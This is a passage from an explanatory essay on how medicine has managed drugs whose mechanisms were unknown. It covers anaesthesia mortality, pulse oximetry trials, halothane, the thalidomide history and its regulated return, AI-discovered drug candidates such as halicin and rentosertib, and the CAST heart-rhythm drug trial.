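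| Source | Deaths counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beecher and Todd, 1948–52 | Anaesthesia to blame, in the reviewers' judgment | 1 in 1,560 |
| Royal College of Anaesthetists, 2021–22 | Any cause, at the initial cardiac arrest | 1 in 12,967 |
| ANZCA, 2018–20 | Anaesthesia wholly or partly to blame | 1 in 63,999 |
| ANZCA, 2018–20 | Anaesthesia alone to blame | About 1 in 350,000 |

The table does not show a simple trend. The two ANZCA rates cover the same patients but differ more than fivefold because they use different definitions. Surgeons now also operate on patients whom earlier surgeons would have thought too old or too ill, which probably hides some of the improvement. In ANZCA's report, 82% of the deaths were of patients over 70. Underreporting makes the improvement look larger than it is. ANZCA accepts that its committees may miss some deaths, and reporting is voluntary in some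 regions.

Even the number of anaesthetics given can be wrong. Australia's reported rate rose from 1 in 79,509 in 1997–1999 to 1 in 56,000 in 2000–2002. Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Safety in Anaesthesia* attributes the rise to officials counting anaesthetics more accurately, not to anaesthesia becoming more dangerous.

These problems contribute to a dispute about how much safer anaesthesia has become. In 2000 the US Institute of Medicine held the field up as a model, citing a fall from two deaths in 10,000 to one in 200,000 or 300,000. *Anesthesia safety* (Lagasse, 2002) reviewed death rates published between 1966 and 2000, added data from two university practices, and concluded that the evidence didn't support the claimed fall. It found that rates had stayed fairly stable in recent decades and that differing definitions accounted for much of the variation. But *Adult perioperative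 cardiac arrest* cites a later review of over 21 million operations, which found a significant fall in rich countries even though patients had become older and sicker.

The long-run fall looks real. Beecher and Todd's rate is about 40 times the broader of ANZCA's two, and missing reports probably don't account for all of that difference. The data can't show which improvement caused the fall.

### The monitoring standards and the Danish trial

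For most of this history the anaesthetist monitored patients by eye, ear and touch. In 1986 Harvard's teaching hospitals published minimum standards that required a trained person to stay with the patient throughout and check breathing and circulation continuously. Many anaesthetists disliked being told how to practise. A hand on the breathing bag and a finger on the pulse were enough to meet the standards, though the hospitals strongly preferred measuring the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. That measurement quickly reveals a breathing tube in the gullet instead of the windpipe, because almost no carbon dioxide comes back.

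The standards also listed a new device, the pulse oximeter, as one option. It clips to a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and uses the part of the signal that varies with the pulse to work out how much oxygen the arterial blood is carrying. Before oximeters, the anaesthetist had to wait for the patient to turn blue or send blood to a laboratory, which could take half an hour. Researchers later found that oximeters can read too high in patients with darker skin when oxygen is low, so the tested range mattered here too. *Further Changes in Basic Monitoring Standards Proposed* (Eichhorn, 1990) reports that American anaesthetists made measuring blood oxygen compulsory in operating rooms from 1 January 1990. In *PACU Oximeters Criticized*, Priano (1990) objected that the rule would hide incompetence and leave trainees dependent on the monitor.

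Investigators in Denmark reported the first large randomised trial of oximetry three years after the rule took effect. They assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have an oximeter or not, from the operating theatre to the recovery room. Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen in 7.9% of patients with an oximeter and 0.4% of those without. Yet 10% of patients with an oximeter had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of those without, and 1.1% died in hospital, compared with 1.0%. Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014), in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, reviewed this trial with four smaller ones and found no evidence that oximetry affected patients' outcomes.

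The 19-fold difference mostly reflects what staff could see. In one of the smaller trials, every patient wore an oximeter, but staff could read only half of them. In the recovery room, low oxygen was 1.5 to 3 times less common among the patients whose readings were visible. So staff responded to the readings and raised oxygen levels, but this didn't lead to fewer complications. Blood oxygen is a surrogate measure here, and Pedersen and colleagues infer that raising it from marginal to satisfactory probably makes no difference to most patients.

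*Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* defends oximetry on the grounds that it exists to prevent rare disasters, which the trial was too small to test for. The Danish investigators classed only seven deaths as possibly due to anaesthesia, three with oximeters and four without. If the true rate of such deaths without oximeters were 1 in 2,500 and oximeters halved it, a trial would need roughly 118,000 patients in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is over ten times as many as the Danish trial had. Complications are common enough that the trial had a good chance of detecting a fall from 9.5% to 8%, so it probably didn't miss a big benefit there.

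A second reply is that Danish hospitals were already very good. Oximeters may matter more where staff are fewer and oxygen supplies fail, but the evidence from such places is mostly observational, and hospitals that buy oximeters tend to improve in other ways at the same time. Anaesthetists also cite their own experience, and 18% of those in the trial said that an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event. In studies of American malpractice claims, reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented 72% of the bad outcomes involving breathing. But these studies had no control group, and reviewers who know that a patient died can easily imagine a warning that would have helped.

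Using an oximeter is still sensible, because it is cheap and gives an earlier warning than blue skin. But the profession made it compulsory without showing that it saved lives. A trial that could settle the question is now unlikely, because few anaesthetists in rich countries would agree to work without an oximeter.

### Why watching the patient works

Anaesthesia is unusually well suited to close monitoring. Its effects appear quickly, and a trained person can recognise many of the dangerous ones. If the drug is inhaled, the patient breathes much of it back out once the supply stops. Each operation is therefore like a small staged rollout, in which the anaesthetist starts the drug, watches how the patient responds, and adjusts the dose throughout.

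Greener's death shows how much a patient's safety depends on what the person watching can do. Someone was with her and may have been feeling her pulse, but two minutes was too little time to save her without an effective means of resuscitation. In practice, doctors could reverse chloroform's effects only to the extent that they learned to keep a patient breathing while it wore off.

The anaesthetist watching the patient also makes mistakes. Gravenstein lists equipment that guards against them: connectors that don't fit the wrong gas cylinder, controls that prevent a mixture with too little oxygen, and alarms that sound if a breathing tube comes loose. None of this equipment requires a theory of unconsciousness, because it protects against oxygen shortage, whose causes doctors understand well. It doesn't prevent every mistake. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *NAP7 report on perioperative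 cardiac arrest* includes six cases in which staff failed to recognise that the breathing tube was in the gullet.

### Halothane and harm after the operation

Halothane, introduced in 1956, seemed like a great advance because it was potent, worked well during surgery and, unlike ether, didn't burn. Then reports appeared of patients whose livers failed after surgery. The first of these patients was a 39-year-old woman in 1958.

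Watching the patient during the operation couldn't have warned the anaesthetist of this injury, because it develops afterwards, when the patient is on a ward or at home and the anaesthetist is looking after someone else. It is also rare, and *Chemical- and Drug-Induced Allergic, Inflammatory, and Autoimmune Diseases Via Haptenation* puts halothane hepatitis at about one case per 10,000 repeated exposures in adults. An anaesthetist who gave halothane to 500 previously exposed adults a year would cause an average of one case every 20 years, and might never hear of it. Liver failure after surgery has other causes, such as infection and shock, so even a doctor who saw a case couldn't be sure that halothane was responsible.

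Only pooled records could answer the question. *Introduction to NAP7 perioperative cardiac arrest* quotes an anaesthetist named Human, who wrote in 1946 that some events are so rare that no anaesthetist will meet one more than four or five times, so everyone must publish what they see. The National Halothane Study, published in 1966, pooled the records of roughly 850,000 operations at 34 American hospitals. It found that fatal liver damage was rare and that patients given halothane were no more likely to die overall than patients given other anaesthetics. This was reassuring about halothane as a whole, but it didn't rule out the drug as the cause of the rare cases.

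A partial explanation did help here. The liver breaks halothane down into fragments that attach to its own proteins, and in susceptible patients the immune system then attacks the altered proteins. *Impact of General Anesthetics on Postoperative Infections* (2025) notes that the risk rises significantly with repeated exposure, as one would expect if the first dose primes the immune system. A doctor who knows this can ask whether a patient has had halothane before and, if so, choose another anaesthetic. The exact mechanism of the injury is still unknown, as is that of the anaesthesia itself.

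Manufacturers responded with new drugs, which at first had no long-term record. Methoxyflurane, introduced in the 1960s, was popular for several years before doctors established that it damaged the kidneys, as *Halothane-induced hepatitis* recounts. Its successors, including isoflurane and sevoflurane, have a lower risk of liver damage, but no one could know that until hospitals had used them on a great many patients.

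## Thalidomide: one unexplained drug under two systems of control

Thalidomide is a sedative that caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children after a German company began selling it in 1957. American doctors have been able to prescribe it since 1998, at first for a complication of leprosy, and a review five years later reported that no patient had become pregnant while taking it. The molecule was the same in both periods, and nobody knew how it worked in 1957 or in 1998, so most of the difference in outcomes came from how people tested the drug, sold it and tracked who was taking it.

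As with halothane's liver damage, watching the patient gave no warning. A woman who took thalidomide early in pregnancy slept well and felt fine, and the harm became visible in her child about eight months later.

### A drug that didn't kill rats

The manufacturer, Chemie Grünenthal, sold thalidomide over the counter in West Germany as Contergan. According to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, the company's 1956 leaflets recommended the drug for uses that included anxiety, tuberculosis, premature ejaculation and fear of being examined. The company also recommended it to pregnant women. Doctors received free samples to hand out for morning sickness, and advertisements in 46 countries described the drug as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. *The Rise, Fall and Subsequent Triumph of Thalidomide* (Rehman, Arfons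 and Lazarus, 2011) puts German sales in 1960 at 14.6 tons, enough for about 146 million doses of 100 milligrams.

The claim that thalidomide was safe came from animal tests. Toxicologists usually measured a drug's toxicity by finding the dose that killed half of a group of rats or mice. They couldn't find one for thalidomide, because the animals survived even very large doses. This looked like an advantage over barbiturates, the standard sleeping pills of the time, which people often used to kill themselves.

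But the rats' survival was a poor measure of the drug's safety. Animals absorb thalidomide badly, so much of those large doses may never have reached their blood. No one formally tested for harm to the fetus either, which companies didn't have to do at the time. A more careful company could easily have taken the obvious extra step of testing pregnant rats, but this would probably have made things worse by making the company more confident that the drug was safe. As Mukhopadhyay (2014) points out in *The drug of good and evil*, thalidomide deforms the limbs of humans, chickens and zebrafish, but not of mice or rats.

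### Frances Kelsey's objections

In September 1960, the American company William S. Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had started work there the month before. In an FDA oral history, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors had chosen it for her because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. The law required Merrell to show that the drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, approval was automatic.

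Kelsey and two colleagues objected. Merrell had sent reports from about 30 doctors, many of which read more like testimonials than studies. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a doctor whose patients had developed tingling and cramps after taking thalidomide for eight months to two years. Nerve damage didn't seem like something a simple sleeping pill should cause. She asked Merrell for more evidence, then asked what happened when pregnant women took the drug. Doctors had recently learned that several medicines harmed babies at doses adults could tolerate, and a fetus might be exposed to thalidomide for months.

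Merrell's only study of pregnancy covered its last stage. Thalidomide does most of its damage between 34 and 49 days after the mother's last period, so the study could not have detected the main danger, however many women took part. Merrell's representative also argued that any problem would have shown up in Europe because so many people there took the drug. That argument was weak because no one in Europe was counting such problems.

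Kelsey said that the news of the birth defects surprised her, and that she had objected to thalidomide mainly because nobody had shown it to be safe. Merrell was willing to print a warning that the drug's safety in pregnancy was unknown. The company wanted it on sale by Christmas 1960, when sedatives sold best, and with better paperwork might have succeeded. Instead, the objections held the drug back for over a year, until evidence of the birth defects arrived from Germany. In effect, Europe was the first stage of a rollout, though nobody had planned it or told the patients.

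The refusal didn't keep thalidomide out of American homes. Merrell sent millions of pills to doctors for what Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* describes as "so-called clinical trials". Kelsey had seen a list of 30 or 40 investigators, but the full list, which the FDA obtained in April 1962, named more than 1,000 doctors. Merrell had told many of them that approval was close and that they needn't bother much with records, and many hadn't told their patients that the drug was experimental. FDA staff went from doctor to doctor collecting pills. They found ten affected children whose mothers had taken the American supplies, and at least seven more whose mothers had got the drug abroad.

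Merrell exposed many people to an unapproved drug and learned almost nothing from it. The company would have learned more from thirty doctors who kept careful records of pregnancies than from a thousand who kept none.

### Finding the cause

The first known victim, the daughter of a Grünenthal employee, was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, before the drug went on sale. Almost five years passed before doctors linked the drug to birth defects. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* mentions heredity, pollution and nuclear tests among the other explanations they considered in the meantime. In 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, and Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician and geneticist, independently made the link to thalidomide. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in Germany that November.

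The link to thalidomide was easier to notice because the most typical defect, phocomelia, was so unusual. The hands or feet grow almost directly from the shoulders or hips, and most doctors would never have seen a case, so even a few in one district looked strange. If thalidomide had caused the same number of miscarriages and nothing else, the link could have gone unnoticed for much longer. It probably did cause miscarriages and stillbirths as well, but nobody knows how many.

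One researcher came close to proving the link between thalidomide and the deformities. H. Weicker, who was studying the German cases, wrote to medical centres across the United States to ask whether they had seen a rise in these deformities. Only Cincinnati, where Merrell was based, had seen one. But according to Kelsey, Weicker had the impression that thalidomide was on general sale in America, as a letter Grünenthal was sending out would have led him to believe. The lack of cases elsewhere therefore seemed to clear the drug. With an accurate record of where the pills had gone, the same replies would have been some of the best evidence against it.

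*The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports that about 5,000 children were affected in West Germany, roughly half the worldwide total. It attributes this partly to the lack of effective drug laws and poor communication between scientists and doctors. As many as 40% of the affected infants died within a year.

### The 1962 law and modern drug trials

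The US Congress had been arguing over drug regulation for five or six years. After the thalidomide story reached the newspapers in the summer of 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments almost immediately and without opposition. The new rules targeted the kind of distribution Merrell had organised. Before giving a new drug to anyone, a company had to send the FDA its animal results and trial plans. It also had to name the doctors involved and report alarming side effects at once, and the doctors had to obtain their patients' consent.

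The amendments also required companies to show that their drugs worked. The legal standard is "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The FDA traditionally asked for two such trials, but since 1997 the law has let it accept one with supporting evidence. The thalidomide case gave little support for requiring proof of effectiveness, because the drug did work as a sedative.

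Companies now test a drug on people in three phases:

- Phase I usually involves a few dozen healthy volunteers. It shows how the body handles the drug and what dose people can tolerate.
- Phase II involves up to a few hundred patients and gives the first real indication of whether the drug works, and at what dose.
- Phase III involves hundreds or thousands of patients. It normally assigns them at random to the drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo, without telling patients or doctors who is getting which.

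Drug trials are a staged rollout, since the company needs acceptable results from one phase to justify the next and the FDA can halt the trials. Monitoring continues after approval because even a trial of 3,000 patients can't rule out a side effect rarer than one in 1,000. Companies must keep passing on reports of harm, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has run an international monitoring programme since 1968.

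Today's human trials might well have missed thalidomide's harm, because researchers usually leave pregnant women out. The better safeguard is that companies now normally test drugs on pregnant animals of two species, typically rats and rabbits, and thalidomide deforms unborn rabbits. To see the need for a second species, people only had to learn that tests on rats could mislead them, not why the drug spared rats.

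None of these requirements involves knowing how a drug works, which is why the FDA could approve modafinil without a known mechanism. But the system depends heavily on honest records, and Kelsey spent much of her later career checking them. Her staff compared doctors' files with what they had reported, and found that some records were very poor and others were false. Companies didn't change their habits immediately either. A few years after thalidomide, another experimental drug, DMSO, spread among doctors in much the same uncontrolled way.

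### Thalidomide returns

In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor at a leprosy hospital in Jerusalem, gave thalidomide to a patient to help him sleep. The patient had erythema nodosum leprosum (ENL), a painful inflammation that some people with leprosy develop, and his skin cleared up within 48 hours. Sheskin tried the drug on others and got the same result, and a randomised trial published by the WHO in 1971 confirmed it. Later, patients with AIDS found that thalidomide helped with mouth ulcers and severe weight loss. Buyers' clubs in large cities began supplying them with pills from the South American black market, some of which were impure. Rehman and colleagues say this trade pushed the FDA to invite applications from drug companies.

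In July 1998, the FDA approved Celgene's application to sell thalidomide for ENL only. DePalma (1998), in *FDA Approves the New Thalidomide*, reported that at least 70–80% of patients on the drug had improved in controlled trials, compared with about 25% on a placebo. He also described distribution restrictions that no American drug had faced before.

Celgene's programme was called the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety, or S.T.E.P.S. Zeldis, Williams and colleagues (1999) explain that it drew on experience with two other dangerous but useful drugs, isotretinoin for acne and clozapine for schizophrenia. Doctors, pharmacies and patients all had to register. A woman who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and have a negative pregnancy test within 24 hours before starting. She was then tested weekly for the first month and monthly after that, or every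 two weeks if her periods were irregular. Each prescription covered 28 days, with no refills, so she couldn't keep taking the drug without seeing her doctor. Patients also filled in confidential surveys about whether they were following the rules, and Celgene promised to change the programme if the results were bad.

The rules also covered men, who had to use condoms. In 1998 nobody knew whether thalidomide got into semen, but by 2003 researchers had found it there, so the precaution turned out to be justified. It's a good example of how to handle a gap in knowledge when a precaution is easy to take and the possible harm is severe.

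The tests alone wouldn't have been enough. Suppose a woman conceived two weeks after the start of her last period, on the same day as a negative test. Her next monthly test would come 42 days after that period began, in the middle of the time when the drug does the most damage, and a single capsule can be enough to cause birth defects. Contraception therefore had to prevent most of the pregnancies, and the tests were there to catch some of its failures.

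In 2003, Perri and Hsu wrote in *A review of thalidomide's history and current dermatological applications* that no patient had become pregnant while taking thalidomide since its return. How much this proves depends on how many of the patients could have become pregnant. Many were men or were past childbearing age, particularly among those with multiple myeloma, a cancer that mostly affects older people. Zero pregnancies among 10,000 fertile women would be much stronger evidence than zero among 100.

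### The same drug in Brazil

Brazil never really stopped using thalidomide, because it has many patients with leprosy. By 1999 doctors had published reports of 33 affected Brazilian children. Mukhopadhyay estimates about 1,000 affected births over the two decades to 2014, and attributes them to inadequate supervision of patients taking the drug. The difference is partly due to the dates covered, but it also suggests that only a small fraction of cases are published.

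The comparison with the United States is imperfect. Leprosy is much more common in Brazil, so more young women would have come into contact with the drug even under identical rules. It's also easier to register every patient when there are few of them and they can see a doctor every month. But Brazilian doctors knew as much about the biology as American ones, and the danger in pregnancy had been known since 1961. The drug still injured children where people shared pills or nobody checked for pregnancy, and a better understanding of how it worked wouldn't have prevented that.

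S.T.E.P.S. also had a gap: it aimed to prevent pregnancies among patients on thalidomide but did not restrict what the drug was used for. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for any condition, and some of these uses went badly. In a trial for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a disease in which the skin dies and peels away, 10 of 12 patients on thalidomide died, compared with 3 of 10 on a placebo. The trial was tiny, but chance would produce such a large difference only about 3% of the time. Thalidomide also seemed to help some transplant patients whose new immune cells were attacking their bodies. But when researchers tested it as a way to prevent that condition, in a trial of 59 patients, about half of whom received a placebo, more of the thalidomide group developed it.

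But doctors found thalidomide's most important modern use by trying it on a disease it wasn't approved for. In 1999 researchers in Arkansas reported that 32% of 84 patients with multiple myeloma had responded to it after other treatments had failed. The FDA approved it for that cancer in 2006, again without a known mechanism.

### What finding the target made possible

Perri and Hsu counted more than 24 proposed explanations of the birth defects alone. DePalma's 1998 article repeated a popular one, that thalidomide comes in two mirror-image forms and only one causes harm. Even if that explanation is right, a pill containing only the other form would not be safe, because the body rapidly converts each form into the other.

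In 2010 Hiroshi Handa and colleagues in Tokyo found that thalidomide binds to a protein called cereblon. This was 12 years after the drug's return and more than 50 after its launch. Cereblon is part of a system that cells use to dispose of proteins. Cereblon selects the proteins that the system tags for destruction, and thalidomide changes which ones it selects.

Researchers had long wondered how one drug could kill one kind of immune cell and stimulate another. In 2014 three groups showed that lenalidomide, a close relative of thalidomide, makes cereblon target two proteins, IKZF1 and IKZF3, for destruction. Cancerous plasma cells die without these proteins. In T cells, another kind of immune cell, the same proteins hold back a growth signal, so destroying them makes the cells more active.

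Before this discovery, Celgene had already made a better drug, lenalidomide, by altering the thalidomide molecule and testing the results. Knowing about cereblon gave chemists a new way to design medicines, because they could now deliberately look for drugs that direct the cell's disposal system at a chosen protein. Such drugs might destroy the many disease-causing proteins that have no convenient place for a drug to block them.

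Knowing the target still left a lot unexplained. In 2014 Handa's group couldn't yet say which protein's loss caused the birth defects. Four years later two other groups identified a strong candidate, SALL4, a protein that thalidomide causes human cells, but not mouse cells, to destroy. Mukhopadhyay also noted that nobody had worked out why thalidomide makes people sleepy, the effect Grünenthal originally sold it for.

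### Medicines found by AI

Drug developers now use AI to search for medicines, and the candidates have to go through the same trials. Halicin, an antibiotic, is probably the best-known example. Researchers at MIT trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules, each labelled by whether it stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and used it to score molecules in large chemical libraries. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics* describes how the researchers then chose molecules to test, partly by score and partly by how little they resembled existing antibiotics. Chemists already knew halicin as an inhibitor of a human enzyme, but nobody had thought of it as an antibiotic.

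The network's output was a high score for halicin, with no explanation. Later laboratory experiments provided one. Bacteria maintain a difference in acidity across their cell membrane and use it as a source of energy, and *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* reports that halicin makes this difference collapse. Human cells also get energy from a difference of this kind, inside their mitochondria, so the mechanism raises a safety question that only further testing can answer.

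Halicin has done well in the laboratory. It stopped *E. coli* carrying various resistance genes at 0.5 to 2 micrograms per millilitre, and it treated infected wounds in mice. It did poorly against drug-resistant *Pseudomonas*, according to *In Vivo Effect of Halicin on Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus-Infected Caenorhabditis elegans*. There are no results from patients. Nature's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance*, published in 2026, reports that antibiotics developed with AI are all still at the preclinical stage, six years after halicin's discovery. (A company called Radical Numerics said in October 2026 that one patient had received bacteria-killing viruses designed by its AI model. It hadn't said whether they helped, as EconoTimes' *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* points out.)

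AI can also help explain how a drug works. Researchers found another antibiotic, enterololin, by testing about 10,000 compounds in the laboratory without AI. They then used an AI tool to predict which bacterial protein it binds to, and confirmed the prediction by altering the genes for the likely proteins. Using AI this way reduces intellectual debt, and the experiments mean that nobody has to rely on the tool's prediction alone.

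Rentosertib has got much further. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target, a protein called TNIK that seems to promote scarring, and then to design a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a candidate for trials took about 18 months. The trials themselves are no faster than usual. "You're moving with the speed of traffic," Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

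| Phase | People | Length of treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 78 healthy volunteers | Short | Acceptable safety |
| IIa | 71 patients in China | 12 weeks | Better lung capacity at the highest single dose |
| III | 320 patients planned | 52 weeks | Expected December 2029 |

The phase IIa trial measured how much air patients could blow out after a full breath. Patients on 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on a placebo lost 20.3, according to company figures in Respiratory Therapy. The gain is striking because lung capacity normally only falls in this disease. But the trial split 71 patients into four groups of about 18, and the 98.4 millilitre gain comes from the best of the three dose groups. If one patient in such a group happened to blow out 360 millilitres more on the day, the group's average would rise by 20. Some patients also had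 side effects, including liver problems, which *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes as rare.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in its phase III trial. The trial will measure lung capacity over a year. This is still a surrogate for survival, but a much better one than lung capacity over twelve weeks. If the trial goes well, the company hopes for approval in September 2030.

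Rentosertib's developers knew its target, TNIK, from the start, which people sometimes cite as a contrast with older drugs. They are still collecting protein measurements from the phase III patients to find out how the drug works, because blocking TNIK is only the first step in a long chain of causes that has to end with a patient breathing more easily. Zhavoronkov thinks TNIK may be involved in more than 60 conditions, and hopes to treat many of them. Blocking a protein with that many roles could also cause side effects in unexpected places. Even if all 320 patients took rentosertib, a side effect that affected one in 500 would have a 53% chance of not appearing in the trial.

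## Heart-rhythm drugs: a sound explanation and more deaths

In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors encainide and flecainide, drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, and had a good explanation of why this should save lives. In a large randomised trial, patients on the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. Yet much of the explanation was correct, unlike the Navy's theory about acid and scurvy.

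### Extra beats and sudden death

Between 8 and 15% of Americans who recovered from a heart attack died within a year, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. About half of those deaths were sudden. Doctors presumed that arrhythmias, disturbances of the heart's rhythm, caused most of the sudden deaths. In the deadliest kind, ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main pumping chambers quiver instead of beating, and blood stops flowing.

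Many survivors also have extra beats, which start in those chambers before the next normal beat is due. Patients often don't notice them, but *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes them as a risk factor for death after a heart attack. The extra beats predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped, so it seemed that suppressing them would prevent some of the deaths.

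Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, lay this reasoning out as a chain. The patient swallows the drug, the blood carries it to the heart, it changes the electrical behaviour of the heart cells, extra beats become rarer, and sudden death becomes less likely. Doctors had good evidence for every link except the last. They knew that the drugs block sodium channels, the ion channels that set off each beat, and they could count a patient's extra beats on a Holter monitor, a portable heart recorder, but nobody had shown that having fewer extra beats made sudden death less likely.

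Earlier trials gave some reason for doubt. Beta-blockers had reduced deaths after heart attacks, but they affect the heart in many ways besides its rhythm. No other heart-rhythm drug had shown a significant benefit. Supporters could reply that most of those trials were small and hadn't selected patients with frequent extra beats.

The FDA approved flecainide in 1985 for a dangerous racing rhythm, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. In *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the cardiologist Maloney (1989) writes that both drugs' labels also covered milder arrhythmias that caused symptoms, if the doctor thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The companies marketed the drugs vigorously, and their advertisements played down the drugs' known ability to cause arrhythmias. By April 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking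 one or the other.

### The trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began with a pilot study of 500 patients, which was too small to measure any effect on deaths. It started the full trial, CAST, at 27 centres in June 1987. CAST enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.

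Before randomising anyone, the investigators gave every patient active drugs and adjusted the dose. They had recruited 2,309 people for this run-in by 30 March 1989, according to *Preliminary report* (1989). The drugs suppressed extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to stay on a drug or take a placebo. Of the 1,727, 272 were in a separate comparison of a third drug, moricizine.

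The run-in tested the theory under favorable conditions, because if the drugs then failed to save lives, nobody could blame a failure to suppress the extra beats. But the comparison left out anyone the drugs killed during the run-in, so the trial may have understated the harm.

On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board saw that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs that month. Many doctors were furious to learn of it from the newspapers, at the same time as their patients. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals, after an average follow-up of ten months.

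| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The difference in risk is

63/755 − 26/743 = 0.0834 − 0.0350 = 0.0484,

or 4.8 percentage points. Dividing 1 by 0.0484 gives about 21, so the drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took them for ten months. Allowing for chance, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 40.

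The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is harder to estimate. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) repeats an estimate that heart-rhythm drugs killed more people each year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. Even counting only American losses, that would be over 40,000 a year, which looks too high for these two drugs. If all 200,000 users had faced the extra risk seen in the trial, the drugs would have killed fewer than 12,000 a year, and many users had other conditions. The estimate may include other drugs of the same kind.

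### Why doctors hadn't noticed

*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) reports that there had been no sign of this danger, though the companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients. People with damaged hearts often die anyway, so without a comparison group each death looks like a result of the disease. A doctor with 20 patients like those in the trial would have expected one or two to die in ten months on the drugs and about one without them, a difference too small to detect from experience.

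Anaesthetists made their drugs safer by watching patients closely, but with heart-rhythm drugs this made matters worse. A doctor who checked the Holter recording saw that the extra beats had disappeared, and so had good reason to continue the prescription.

### Why the surrogate measure failed

The number of extra beats was a surrogate measure for the risk of death, as acidity had been for protection against scurvy. It did predict death, but a drug can change a predictor without changing what it predicts. Extra beats may be partly a sign of damaged muscle, which the drugs didn't repair. A drug can also affect survival in ways the surrogate doesn't capture. The trial measured only the net result, so suppressing extra beats may have saved a few patients while the drugs killed more in some other way.

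The investigators wrote in 1991 that they didn't know how the drugs had caused the deaths. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* gives the explanation that many cardiologists now accept. Electrical signals travel slowly through heart muscle that is scarred or short of blood, and the drugs slow them further by blocking sodium channels. A signal can then circle the damaged area and return after the muscle has recovered, setting off another beat, and then another. This can turn into fibrillation.

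Several details of the trial fit this account. The extra deaths were spread over the whole ten months, as expected if the drugs were most dangerous when a patient's blood supply happened to fail. Patients on the drugs had no more non-fatal arrhythmias or heart attacks than those on placebo, so the drugs seem to have made such events more lethal rather than more common. Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues reported increased risk after a type of heart attack that often leaves living muscle with a poor blood supply (*Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*). But researchers developed this explanation after the deaths, and no one has tested it as rigorously as the trial tested the drugs.

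The early results showed no significant excess of deaths among patients on moricizine, so the investigators continued testing it in a second trial. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. The investigators stopped that trial too, in 1991.

Better-chosen surrogates can also fail. *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013) describes the drug dalcetrapib. In early trials it raised HDL, the form of cholesterol associated with a lower risk of heart disease, and even seemed to shrink the fatty deposits in patients' arteries slightly. Both are surrogates for heart disease, and the second is quite close to it, but investigators stopped a large trial in 2012 because the drug was not preventing heart disease.

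### Is evidence of a mechanism necessary?

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what such cases show. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed what is now called the Russo–Williamson thesis. It holds that to establish a causal claim in medicine, one normally has to establish that the supposed cause and effect are correlated, after allowing for other factors that could explain the link, and that some mechanism connects them and can account for the correlation.

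Correlations can arise without any causal link. Clarke, Russo, Williamson and colleagues give the example of bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice, which have both risen for unrelated reasons. Evidence of a mechanism isn't enough to establish an overall effect either, because another mechanism may cancel it out. Exercise burns calories but also increases appetite, so knowing about both isn't enough to predict whether exercise will make someone thinner. Clarke and colleagues compare combining the two kinds of evidence to reinforced concrete, in which the steel resists stretching and the concrete resists crushing.

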